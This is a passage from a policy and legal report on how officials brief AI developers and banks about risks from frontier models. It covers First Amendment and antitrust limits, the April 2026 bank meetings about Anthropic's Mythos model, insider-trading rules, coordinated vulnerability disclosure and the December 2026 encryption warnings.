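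The NRA still lost its claim for damages against Vullo. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. The court pointed to the weak link between apparently valid enforcement against an insurer and harm to the NRA's own speech, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's second petition on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

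Third parties find it even harder to sue when a company had its own reasons to comply. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. To get an order against future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that an official would cause a platform to restrict one of them in the near future. They could not, partly because the platforms had started removing such posts before most of their contacts with officials, and partly because those contacts had largely subsided by 2022.

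The government settled the case in March 2026. The resulting court order bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from threatening to punish social media companies to make them remove protected speech. It expressly allows officials to give companies information that they are free to use as they wish, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026). The order covers only five named platforms, so it does not govern CISA's dealings with AI developers, but its distinction between information and threats is a good guide for any host. In announcing the settlement, the Justice Department (2026) said that the Biden administration had "coerced" the companies. This is one administration's judgment of its predecessor, and the Supreme Court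 made no such finding.

Lawyers disagree about how far *Vullo* goes. Lakier reads it as a flat ban on using threats or promises to suppress speech, however small the threat and whether or not it works. Before the decision, some courts had found a violation only when the pressure was strong enough to overwhelm the company. Lakier admits that the justices did not expressly reject those earlier rulings, so some judges may still follow them. An official preparing for a meeting should assume that the stricter reading is right, since it still allows her to do everything she legitimately needs to do.

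At a meeting about a new model, an official can say that the model is dangerous, urge banks to patch their systems and criticize a developer's release plans. She would be in serious legal trouble if she offered to drop an unrelated inquiry in return for the developer withdrawing a research paper that embarrassed the government. Threatening to cancel a contract unless the company stopped its model from criticizing a minister would probably be unlawful too, although American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output.

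Most requests at these meetings are about conduct, such as repairing software or holding back a product, and the speech cases give companies much less protection against those requests. But an agency still needs legal authority before it punishes anyone, and it generally has to give the company a chance to respond. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin also found a breach of the duty to give the company that chance. She noted that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology worked, and that the company could easily have corrected the mistake if asked.

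### What rivals may agree in front of officials

A meeting with several developers brings together competitors, and the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An official's presence does not protect such agreements. In a 1940 case against Socony-Vacuum and other oil companies, the Supreme Court held that government employees' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal.

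Rivals can still listen to the same briefing, answer officials' technical questions and jointly ask for a new law. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. Discussing release dates, prices or plans for particular customers is much riskier.

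In a hypothetical meeting, a cyber agency hosts four developers that all use the same free program to keep their AI agents inside a test environment. An official explains a flaw, found by government testers, that lets an agent out, and provides a fix. One developer says it has seen an agent use the flaw and tells the others what traces to look for in their records. Each company then repairs its own systems. This is very likely lawful, because the four can still compete on price, quality and timing as freely as before.

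Later in the meeting the official mentions that all four companies plan to release new models within a month, and asks whether they could wait 90 days. One chief executive says he will wait if the others do, and the other three agree. The four competitors have now agreed to keep products off the market. Their customers get better models three months later, and none of the four risks losing business to the others by waiting.

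In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence similar to the one the companies would make. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court held that the society could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A judge might look more favourably on a short delay to repair a specific, proven flaw than on a general pause, but no court has ruled on either. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause in AI development that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

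The official has safer ways to ask for the delay. She can speak to each developer alone and let each decide for itself, as long as she doesn't tell any of them what the others said. But a developer may refuse to wait if it thinks its rivals won't. If only a joint delay will work, the government needs a legal basis for it. Congress could pass a law, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows voluntary agreements between companies under the supervision of the Justice Department and the FTC. The act also gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up one of these agreements in 2020 to distribute medical supplies during the pandemic.

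Companies have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors than they used to. In December 2024 the two competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on the subject, which dated from 2000. They said the guidelines were no longer reliable, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance* (2026), a submission from a technology policy institute. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidance and took comments until 21 May, as the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) announced.

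This uncertainty can stop companies from sharing even information that the law allows them to share. Just Security reported that employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason the developers don't work together more. A host can ease those worries by sending the agenda to the companies' lawyers beforehand and having a competition lawyer attend the meeting and interrupt if anyone mentions a release date.

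## Warning the firms a model could harm: the bank meetings of April 2026

On Tuesday 7 April 2026, Bessent and Powell met the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington to warn them about Mythos. By the end of the month, officials in Canada, Britain, India and Japan had also met their banks about the model. The American meeting came first, and officials published less about it than about any of the others.

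### The Treasury meeting of 7 April

Bessent and Powell could gather the bankers quickly because most of them were already in the city, where the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, was meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the invitations went out while the executives were in town. Every bank invited was systemically important, according to Bloomberg. The Forum's eight members all are too, so it is hard to tell whether officials chose these banks only for their importance or partly because their chief executives were nearby.

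Bloomberg named five of the people Bessent and Powell summoned: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. His absence probably mattered less than anyone else's would have, since JPMorgan, a launch partner of Project Glasswing, already had access to Mythos. Neither news agency said whether he sent a deputy, or whether the heads of the Forum's two other members, BNY and State Street, were there.

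The officials told the executives to take the model seriously and use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The advice was awkward because the same administration's Pentagon was fighting in court to keep Anthropic's products out of military work. Banks could also follow it only if Anthropic gave them access. Within a week, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were testing Mythos, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). The meeting may have pushed them to start, but some may already have had access before 7 April.

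The meeting stayed secret for two days, until Bloomberg reported it on Thursday 9 April. Reuters followed the same day with two sources of its own. Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on Fox News, saying that the bankers had been in town and that Bessent had brought them to the Treasury, "along with Jay Powell", and gone through the cyber risks. Most of the other details come from anonymous sources.

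| Detail | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Bessent and Powell met bankers at the Treasury about cyber risks | Hassett, on television |
| Anthropic had discussed Mythos with US officials | Anthropic, publicly |
| Names of the five chief executives | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Dimon's absence | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and Reuters |
| Invitations at short notice | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and Reuters |
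| Advice to use Mythos to find flaws | Bloomberg, without a named source |
| Anthropic briefed senior officials and important people in industry before the release | One unnamed person who spoke to Reuters |

Anthropic was probably not at the meeting. Neither agency listed anyone from the company among the participants, and in the remarks Reuters quoted, Hassett mentioned only the bankers, Bessent and Powell. If the company was absent, the bankers could not ask it how long it would keep the model restricted or when they would get access to it.

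Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence to mean that officials feared for the whole financial system and were not pursuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. This interpretation makes sense, although it comes from unnamed people. President Trump had been attacking Powell over interest rates for more than a year, so the Fed chair had little reason to help the White House in a fight with a company. It also fits with regulators' existing requirement that banks hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks.

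### Four other governments meet their banks

The Bank of Canada met with banks on Friday 10 April, three days after the Treasury did. It did not need a special summons because it already ran the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, whose members include the six largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance department and the bank regulator. A person familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg that the executives shared information and did not discuss any active or imminent attack.

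Canadian officials confirmed the meeting on the record. Karadeglija (2026), reporting for The Canadian Press, quoted a Bank of Canada spokesperson as saying that the group had met and discussed Mythos. The bank regulator said it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines. This response was cautious, but officials still knew little. A week later Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada's governor, said that nobody yet knew the full implications of Mythos (Lord, 2026).

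In Britain the first news came from the press, and PYMNTS noted that the Bank of England and two other authorities declined to comment. The Bank had put Mythos on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which it chairs with the lobby group UK Finance. According to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*, the group's members include the chief executives of Britain's eight largest banks, four companies that run financial infrastructure, and two insurers. The group met on 22 April, fifteen days after the American meeting.

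Afterwards the two chairs announced that the financial services industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The public had little reason to rely on this, because the banks were partly vouching for themselves and the passages news agencies quoted contained no test results or other evidence. In May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority warned in a joint statement (available from the FCA) that firms that had neglected basic security would probably become increasingly exposed. Perhaps the largest banks were ready and others were not, but the April announcement covered the whole industry.

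India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met the heads of commercial banks on 23 April. According to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026), Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented. She told banks to hire the best security specialists available and to report anything suspicious immediately. She also asked the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint system for responding to attacks. Lokmat Times' *Sitharaman holds meeting with banks on emerging threats linked to AI models* reported that officials from the central bank, the national payments company and the government's cyber emergency team also attended. Apart from immediate reporting, the published advice set no deadlines.

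The Japanese government was the most open about its meeting. Satsuki Katayama, the minister for finance and financial services, confirmed it two days beforehand in a press conference transcribed by Japan's Financial Services Agency. She spoke to reporters again right after the meeting ended on 24 April, and *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (Financial Services Agency, 2026) records her answers. The heads of the three largest banks had each brought their security chief. Katayama refused to repeat what the central bank governor had said, which shows that a minister can describe a meeting publicly while keeping individuals' remarks private.

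The Japanese participants agreed to set up a working group, which Katayama compared to a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance. By 12 May it had 36 members, including internet banks, according to *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026).

| Meeting | Special or existing forum | Participants from industry | What officials made public |
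|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 7 April | Special | Heads of systemically important banks | Nothing until the leak, then Hassett's remarks |
| Canada, 10 April | Existing | Executives of the largest banks and other financial firms | Brief confirmations by spokespeople |
| Britain, 22 April | Existing | Large banks, insurers and infrastructure companies | A joint statement that the industry was "prepared" |
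| India, 23 April | Special | Heads of commercial banks | A summary of the ministers' advice |
| Japan, 24 April | Special | Heads and security chiefs of the three largest banks; the stock exchange | Notice two days ahead, then a press conference |

The American meeting may have prompted some of the others. The Canadian group met the day after Bloomberg's report, and Katayama referred to recent talks among finance ministers at the G7, the G20 and the IMF. But all these governments had also seen Anthropic's announcement, and most would probably have spoken to their banks even without the American meeting, though perhaps a little later.

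### What regulators did next

Over the following months, regulators asked much more of banks than anyone had asked of them in April. They were usually responding to Mythos and later models, and few of their measures have a documented link to the April meetings.

The European Central Bank (ECB) made the most specific demand. It called the roughly 111 large euro-area banks it supervises to a meeting on 26 May. Bloomberg's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026) quoted Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board, as saying that the ECB had been raising these security problems with banks for years and that banks now needed to deal with them faster.

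On 7 July the chair of the ECB's supervisory board wrote to the chief executive of every bank the ECB supervises directly. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked each bank to submit a plan for repairing its weaknesses by 31 October. Some headlines wrongly gave the impression that the repairs themselves were due by then. Each plan had to list the measures, the money and staff for them, the people responsible and the dates for finishing. The most urgent items were faster patching, better detection of intruders and checks on suppliers, while replacing old technology could take longer. To free up staff for this work, Buch postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027.

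Supervisors then discuss each plan with the bank and compare all the plans to find common weaknesses (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). The demand also covers the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, American Banker, 2026). Bessent and Powell had summoned the heads of all four banks in April, apparently without asking for anything in writing.

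Buch did not mention Mythos or any of the April meetings, and wrote that the threat did not depend on a single tool. The law firm Linklaters still interpreted the short-term part of the plans as a response to models like Mythos, in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). Buch cited a warning published the same day by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system. The closest she came to a link with April was in an annex, where she recommended guidance that the British group CMORG had written in June.

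The connection is easier to follow in Britain, because CMORG kept working on the subject after its April meeting. It planned another meeting for early May with a wider range of firms, according to James's *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*. On 14 May it held a webinar on frontier AI, which the authorities recommended to all regulated firms. In its June guidance, CMORG warned that banks might have to repair flaws in days rather than weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

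The Bank of England also pressed banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. In October its deputy governor said banks could no longer assume that their defences would withstand AI-enabled attacks, The Indian Express reported. But this work began before Mythos, so the April meeting can at most have sped it up. The joint statement of May referred firms to advice on cyber resilience that the British authorities had published in October 2025.

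American regulators spent the autumn questioning banks about their own use of AI. According to Reuters, the Fed and two other regulators asked how banks control AI agents, whether they rely on agents for cyber defence, and whether they use Chinese-developed technology. The April warning, by contrast, was about attackers using a model against banks. Reuters described the questions as an addition to earlier scrutiny and cited recent incidents as background, but did not mention the Treasury meeting.

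In early December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee that the Fed was working closely with the financial sector to understand how firms used AI to find and patch flaws. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* traced the Fed's concern to the release of Mythos, again without mentioning the meeting. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the regulators were taking the threat seriously. She pointed out that an intruder had just broken into the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

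The G7 finance ministers agreed in October to hold tabletop exercises, in which officials rehearse their response to an imagined AI-driven attack and then correct their emergency manuals. Banks may take part, depending on the scenario. Katayama, who had predicted in April that the G7 would take up the subject, announced the decision. But she attributed the plan to discussions among the ministers' deputies and did not link it to her meeting with the Japanese banks or Bessent's with the American ones.

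### The outage of November 2026

On Monday 16 November, thousands of customers of several large American banks reported trouble reaching their accounts or sending money. The fault was at JPMorgan. Customers of Bank of America, Citigroup and others noticed it because their payments to and from JPMorgan accounts slowed, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and said there had been no cyberattack. An FBI official traced the problem to software the bank had released that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. By evening, transactions were going through normally.

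Six days later, Bessent said in CBS News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026) that banks were patching their security systems because of advances in AI, and that a patch had caused the glitch at JPMorgan. He compared it to a vaccine that leaves a person with a sore arm. This fits the FBI official's account, but a software release could just as easily contain a new feature, and JPMorgan had mentioned only a bug. Bessent did not mention the April meeting either. Even if he was right about the patch, JPMorgan would be a poor example of the meeting's influence, because it already had Mythos and its chief executive did not attend.

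His explanation does point to a real drawback of the advice that regulators had been giving since April. A bank that patches in days has less time to test each patch, and a mistake at a bank of JPMorgan's size also affects its competitors' customers. The British authorities had foreseen this in May, when they told firms to repair flaws faster but also to manage the operational risks of doing so. An outage of a few hours is still much better than a successful attack, but a regulator who measures only how quickly banks install patches will miss the damage that hurried patches do.

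### Did the warning buy time?

Banks had time to prepare because Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. The most a warning could do was help them use that time well. Defenders of the Treasury meeting can argue that it did so by raising the subject with the few people who could immediately move money and staff, and that American banks were testing the model within days.

Critics can reply that the banks already knew. JPMorgan was a launch partner, and according to Reuters' source, Anthropic had briefed important people in the industry before the release. Mueller reported that banks had themselves warned about the Federal Reserve's payment systems, though it isn't clear whether they had done so by April. Bessent and Powell may therefore have told some of the bankers little that was new.

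But a bank can know about a weakness for years without fixing it. In her July letter, Buch told banks to deal promptly with problems that supervisors had already found, including in a 2024 stress test. Elderson made a similar complaint. The Japanese banks told Katayama that they were already gathering information on the threat, but they welcomed the meeting because each could work out only so much alone. On this evidence, telling large banks what they already know can be worthwhile if it gets them to act or cooperate, though it is uncertain whether it did so in Washington.

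The Fed could check whether the meeting led banks to repair serious flaws faster. Its examiners could compare how quickly the invited banks repaired such flaws before and after 7 April, and do the same for the next largest banks, such as PNC and U.S. Bank. If both groups sped up equally, the cause was probably Anthropic's announcement rather than the meeting. The comparison would be imperfect because some of the invited banks also had Mythos to help them find flaws.

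Smaller banks have a stronger complaint. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and Bessent and Powell invited only a handful. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported any plan to pass the warning on to the rest. On the day of Japan's meeting, a reporter asked Katayama about regional banks, and she said only that her agency supervises them all. But her working group soon expanded to include many more firms, and the British authorities wrote to the whole industry within weeks.

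Small American banks could read Anthropic's announcement and guidance from FS-ISAC, the industry's information-sharing centre, but most could not get access to Mythos. Even the large euro area banks had no access in mid-May, when Elderson said that this was "not an excuse for inaction", according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks* reported that the ECB wanted American banks with Mythos to share their findings with European banks that lacked it. Bessent and Powell could have asked the banks with Mythos to help small American banks.

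The officials could also have written to every other bank that week. Nothing they reportedly told the chief executives was too secret for a letter, and a small bank with a two-person security team needed the advice more than Goldman Sachs did.

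## Sharing sensitive information and agreeing what to say in public

Bessent and Powell's April warning apparently contained nothing that an attacker could use, but other warnings contain details that would help one. In a hypothetical case, a developer tells officials that its unreleased model can break into a program that hospitals use to store patient records. The hospitals need to know the program's name, which versions have the flaw and what to switch off, but not how the attack works. Even the name alone helps an attacker, who can set another model to search the program for flaws overnight.

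The same facts could harm the developer, since an account of what the model did may reveal to competitors how the company tests its models and when it will release the next one. Anyone who hears the program's name before the public does could also profit by betting against its maker's shares.

### What to tell whom

A general warning is hard to misuse but also hard to act on. Officials can decide how much detail to give by writing down the action they want and adding only what someone needs to carry it out. For example, they might tell hospitals to switch off remote access in version 4 of the affected software by Friday.

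Officials who want to share secret intelligence with companies must decide who may hear it. In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day security clearances and briefed them by secure video on who was behind a long series of attacks on their websites. People who hear secrets this way can't repeat them to their engineers. Intelligence agencies often avoid this problem by writing a version of the report for wider release below a "tear line". If that version includes the instructions companies need, officials rarely need to clear anyone.

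People tend to get version numbers wrong when they only hear them, but a written brief can leak word for word. A sensible compromise is to hand out a page of instructions and explain the reasons aloud. The page can carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to show who may see a document, from red (only the people at the meeting) to clear (anyone). The labels have no legal force of their own.

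Officials should tell the people who can repair the flaw first, then usually the suppliers whose repairs protect many others, then the firms that have to install those repairs, then the public. Early notice gives a firm a commercial advantage, because it can advertise that it is already protected while its rivals are just learning of the flaw from the news. Officials can limit that advantage by telling each group soon after the last.

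The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal a developer's trade secrets without legal authority. A developer could abuse this protection by calling an embarrassing test result a trade secret, so officials should ask the developer before the meeting to mark exactly which passages are secret and explain why.

### Trading on what the meeting revealed

Federal ethics rules forbid executive-branch officials from using non-public information for anyone's private gain. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that insider trading law covers both these officials and members of Congress. An official who learns in a meeting that a company's program is flawed, and sells shares in that company before the flaw is public, can go to prison.

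An executive who learns that her own company is exposed is an ordinary insider. If the news is important enough to move the share price, she can't trade the company's shares until it makes the news public, even if she worked out part of it herself. In 2017 Jun Ying, a technology manager at the credit bureau Equifax, deduced from partial information that hackers had broken into the company. He sold shares for more than $950,000 before the breach was announced and received a four-month prison sentence.

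The law is less clear about whether executives can trade on what they learn about other companies. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that people commit fraud if they trade on information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, a promise of confidentiality creates such a duty, so an executive who promised nothing may be free to trade. In 2009, a federal judge in Texas ruled that a promise of confidentiality was not enough without a promise not to trade, but an appeals court set aside that ruling without settling the point.

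This problem came up in July 2008, when Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson met a group of hedge fund managers in New York. Bloomberg reported three years later that he had described how the government might take over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which would nearly wipe out their shareholders. The government took over both companies seven weeks after the meeting. Bloomberg did not establish that anyone had traded on what Paulson said.

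A host can close most of this gap by asking everyone to promise in writing, before the briefing, to keep the information secret and not to trade on it or pass it to colleagues who trade. Publishing soon afterwards, while the stock market is closed, also helps, though less with cryptocurrencies, which trade day and night. American regulators treat Bitcoin as a commodity, so most securities rules don't apply to it, but a commodities rule from 2011 similarly bans trading in breach of a duty.

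Developers with listed shares must also follow Regulation FD. It requires a company that gives investors or securities firms important non-public information about itself to publish that information, unless the recipients have agreed to keep it confidential. The rule now applies to Anthropic, which recently sold shares to the public, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If Anthropic briefs bankers on an unreleased model, its lawyers will probably want the bankers to promise confidentiality in writing.

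### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers have a routine for handling a software flaw. The finder tells the maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The maker confirms it, then writes and tests a patch. If several makers' products share the flaw, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can get them to work to one timetable. Everyone keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date, when the makers publish the patch and a notice. The finder may publish the technical details then or some weeks later.

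A deadline stops the maker from delaying action on the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

Secrecy gets harder as more companies have to prepare. In June 2017 researchers told Intel about flaws in its processors, later known as Meltdown and Spectre. The companies involved planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out much of the problem from changes to the Linux operating system, so the companies had to announce them six days early. Intel had not warned the US government's cyber emergency team.

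A model that finds hundreds of flaws at once makes the timetable unworkable. Suppose a volunteer team can repair five serious flaws a week and receives 200 in one day. After 90 days it will have repaired about 64. If the finder then publishes everything, attackers learn of 136 unpatched flaws. If the finder waits for the last repair, the flaws have to stay secret for 40 weeks, and another model may well find them in the meantime.

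The finder can ease the problem by reporting the worst flaws first and including a tested patch with each report. Officials would probably do more good by persuading large companies to pay for extra maintainers than by asking for flaws to be kept secret longer.

A weakness in encryption is even harder to handle. Encryption scrambles data using mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a shortcut, no company can patch the mathematics, so every bank, website and phone maker has to switch to a different method, which takes years. Officials can't keep the weakness secret for that long, so they have to warn the public while the details are still dangerous.

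### The encryption warnings of late 2026

The American government faced this problem in early December 2026, just after a separate discovery had caused alarm. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of researchers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers results from its unreleased Claude models on 16 November.

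Hints came out before the papers did. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough" was coming in the theory of code-breaking but would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's website. He then said this was not an announcement, but people were already speculating about a breakthrough, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

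On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers. One described an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards meant to withstand future quantum computers that could break much of today's encryption. The attack itself needs a quantum computer and beats older methods only on keys far larger than anyone uses. The review group called the required computation "galactic" and advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards.

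Anthropic had followed the usual practice of showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the government, but the public had heard only rumours. On 1 December Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

On 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. It called the danger, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day, it issued a calmer joint statement with two other cybersecurity bodies, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

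Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA had not named the companies or the algorithms. The joint statement also gave no timetable, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

| | NSA notice | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Operators and suppliers of national security systems, such as classified networks and weapons | Industry and the public |
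| Danger | A "significant threat" | Not an "immediate and widespread threat" |
| Request | Speed up the move to post-quantum encryption immediately | Upgrade "expeditiously" |
| Affected algorithms | Not named | Not named |

Late that day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a statement supporting the government's advice. It followed private briefings, according to Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on X: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that his firm could not give all the details yet, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

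When people pressed Prince on which systems to worry about, he named RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, which help protect web traffic, online banking and cryptocurrency wallets. The public got the most useful detail from an executive's social media posts. It isn't clear whether he was repeating the briefing or giving his own judgment.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Officials had discussed the matter with the Accord's signatories two days earlier. The weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the government waited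 before warning anyone.

The White House circulated the companies' statement on X together with one from Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described this as an attempt to avoid repeating the earlier confusion, and quoted a US official saying that "bank accounts are not being drained". As of 5 December, neither the agencies nor the companies had named the weakened algorithms in their statements.

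### What the two government statements did to public understanding

The statements of 2 December are compatible. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that they were "answering different questions". Spies can copy encrypted data today and read it years later, once they can break the encryption, so the danger depends on how long the data must stay secret.

In a test proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, the owner of secret data adds the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years it will take to switch to new encryption. If the sum is greater than the number of years until someone can break the old encryption, the owner is already late. Suppose the switch takes five years and the old encryption will last another 15. A weapon design that must stay secret for 25 years fails the test, because 25 plus 5 is 30, which is more than 15. The threat to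 it is already significant, although nobody can read the design yet. A payment card that expires in three years passes, because the sum is only eight.

Several news reports misstated what the government had said. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reported that the government saw no immediate threat but that "its own NSA disagrees", although the NSA had signed both statements. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributed to the agency a claim it had not made. Even the specialist reporters Matishak and Martin attributed a phrase from the NSA's notice to the joint statement. By the next morning, Geller (2026) was reporting in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. These articles show how journalists understood the statements, but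 they are only a rough guide to what the public believed.

A more harmful mistake was to confuse Wednesday's warning with Monday's papers. Anthropic's papers were about the new encryption, while the NSA was worried about encryption already in use. Anyone who thought they described the same discovery could conclude that the new standards were weak and delay the switch that the NSA wanted. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the discoveries were different, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Including this in both statements would have revealed very little to an attacker.

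Investors had to guess as well. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quoted the venture capitalist Nic Carter, who suggested that either a lab had found a faster way to break older encryption on ordinary computers or the NSA was worried about Anthropic's papers. Caputo and colleagues reported that Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply that week. The rumours had started before the government said anything, so its statements can't have caused all of this.

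Officials were reasonably vague because a hostile government that learns a particular algorithm has a shortcut also learns that its own search is worth the money. But they had already confirmed that some encryption in use was weaker than people thought, and RSA and elliptic curves were the obvious candidates. By 2 December, withholding the names was probably doing more harm through confusion than it prevented.

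The statements of 5 December were clearer, but the companies and the government had consulted each other, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The companies cited no outside review of the undisclosed weaknesses. They did promise to move their own systems to new encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. This is better evidence, because the move is expensive and companies wouldn't make it for a trivial weakness.

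### A model public statement

The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did better on 2 December by separating his audiences. He told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and recommended a "measured approach" for most others, as Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported. American officials could have published one statement along the same lines. The following version is invented:

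> AI companies have found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption now in use. We know of no attack that uses them. The weaknesses are unrelated to the results Anthropic published on Monday, and they do not affect the new post-quantum standards. We can't say how soon others will find them or how soon an attack could become practical. We are withholding the technical details to give defenders time. Operators of national security systems should follow the NSA's notice, attached below. Companies should list where they use older encryption, starting with data that must stay secret for ten years or more. Everyone else should install updates as usual. You do not need to move your money. We will post the next update on this page at noon on Saturday 5 December, even if we have nothing new to report.

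Officials should include the sentence about attacks only if it is true, and the public record does not show what they knew on 2 December. In the joint statement they actually issued, NSA officials and their colleagues gave their assessment of the danger in the fifth paragraph, after passages on American leadership and prosperity. A worried reader needs that assessment at the top. Before publishing, officials could ask someone who wasn't at the meeting to read the draft and say what she would do next.

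The host should also agree with the companies on how to answer questions. A company could say, "The government has briefed us, and our advice to customers is on our website," which is truthful and directs people to advice they can act on. But a company that thinks the official statement is wrong must remain free to say so. An official who threatened to punish it for doing so would face the First Amendment limits that the Supreme Court set out in *Vullo*.

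## Asking developers for promises and checking whether they kept them

Officials have almost no legal power to stop a developer from releasing a model, so when they meet developers they usually ask for promises. American and British officials collected several in 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since tried to work out which the companies kept, and found many too vague to check.

### How a meeting produces a promise

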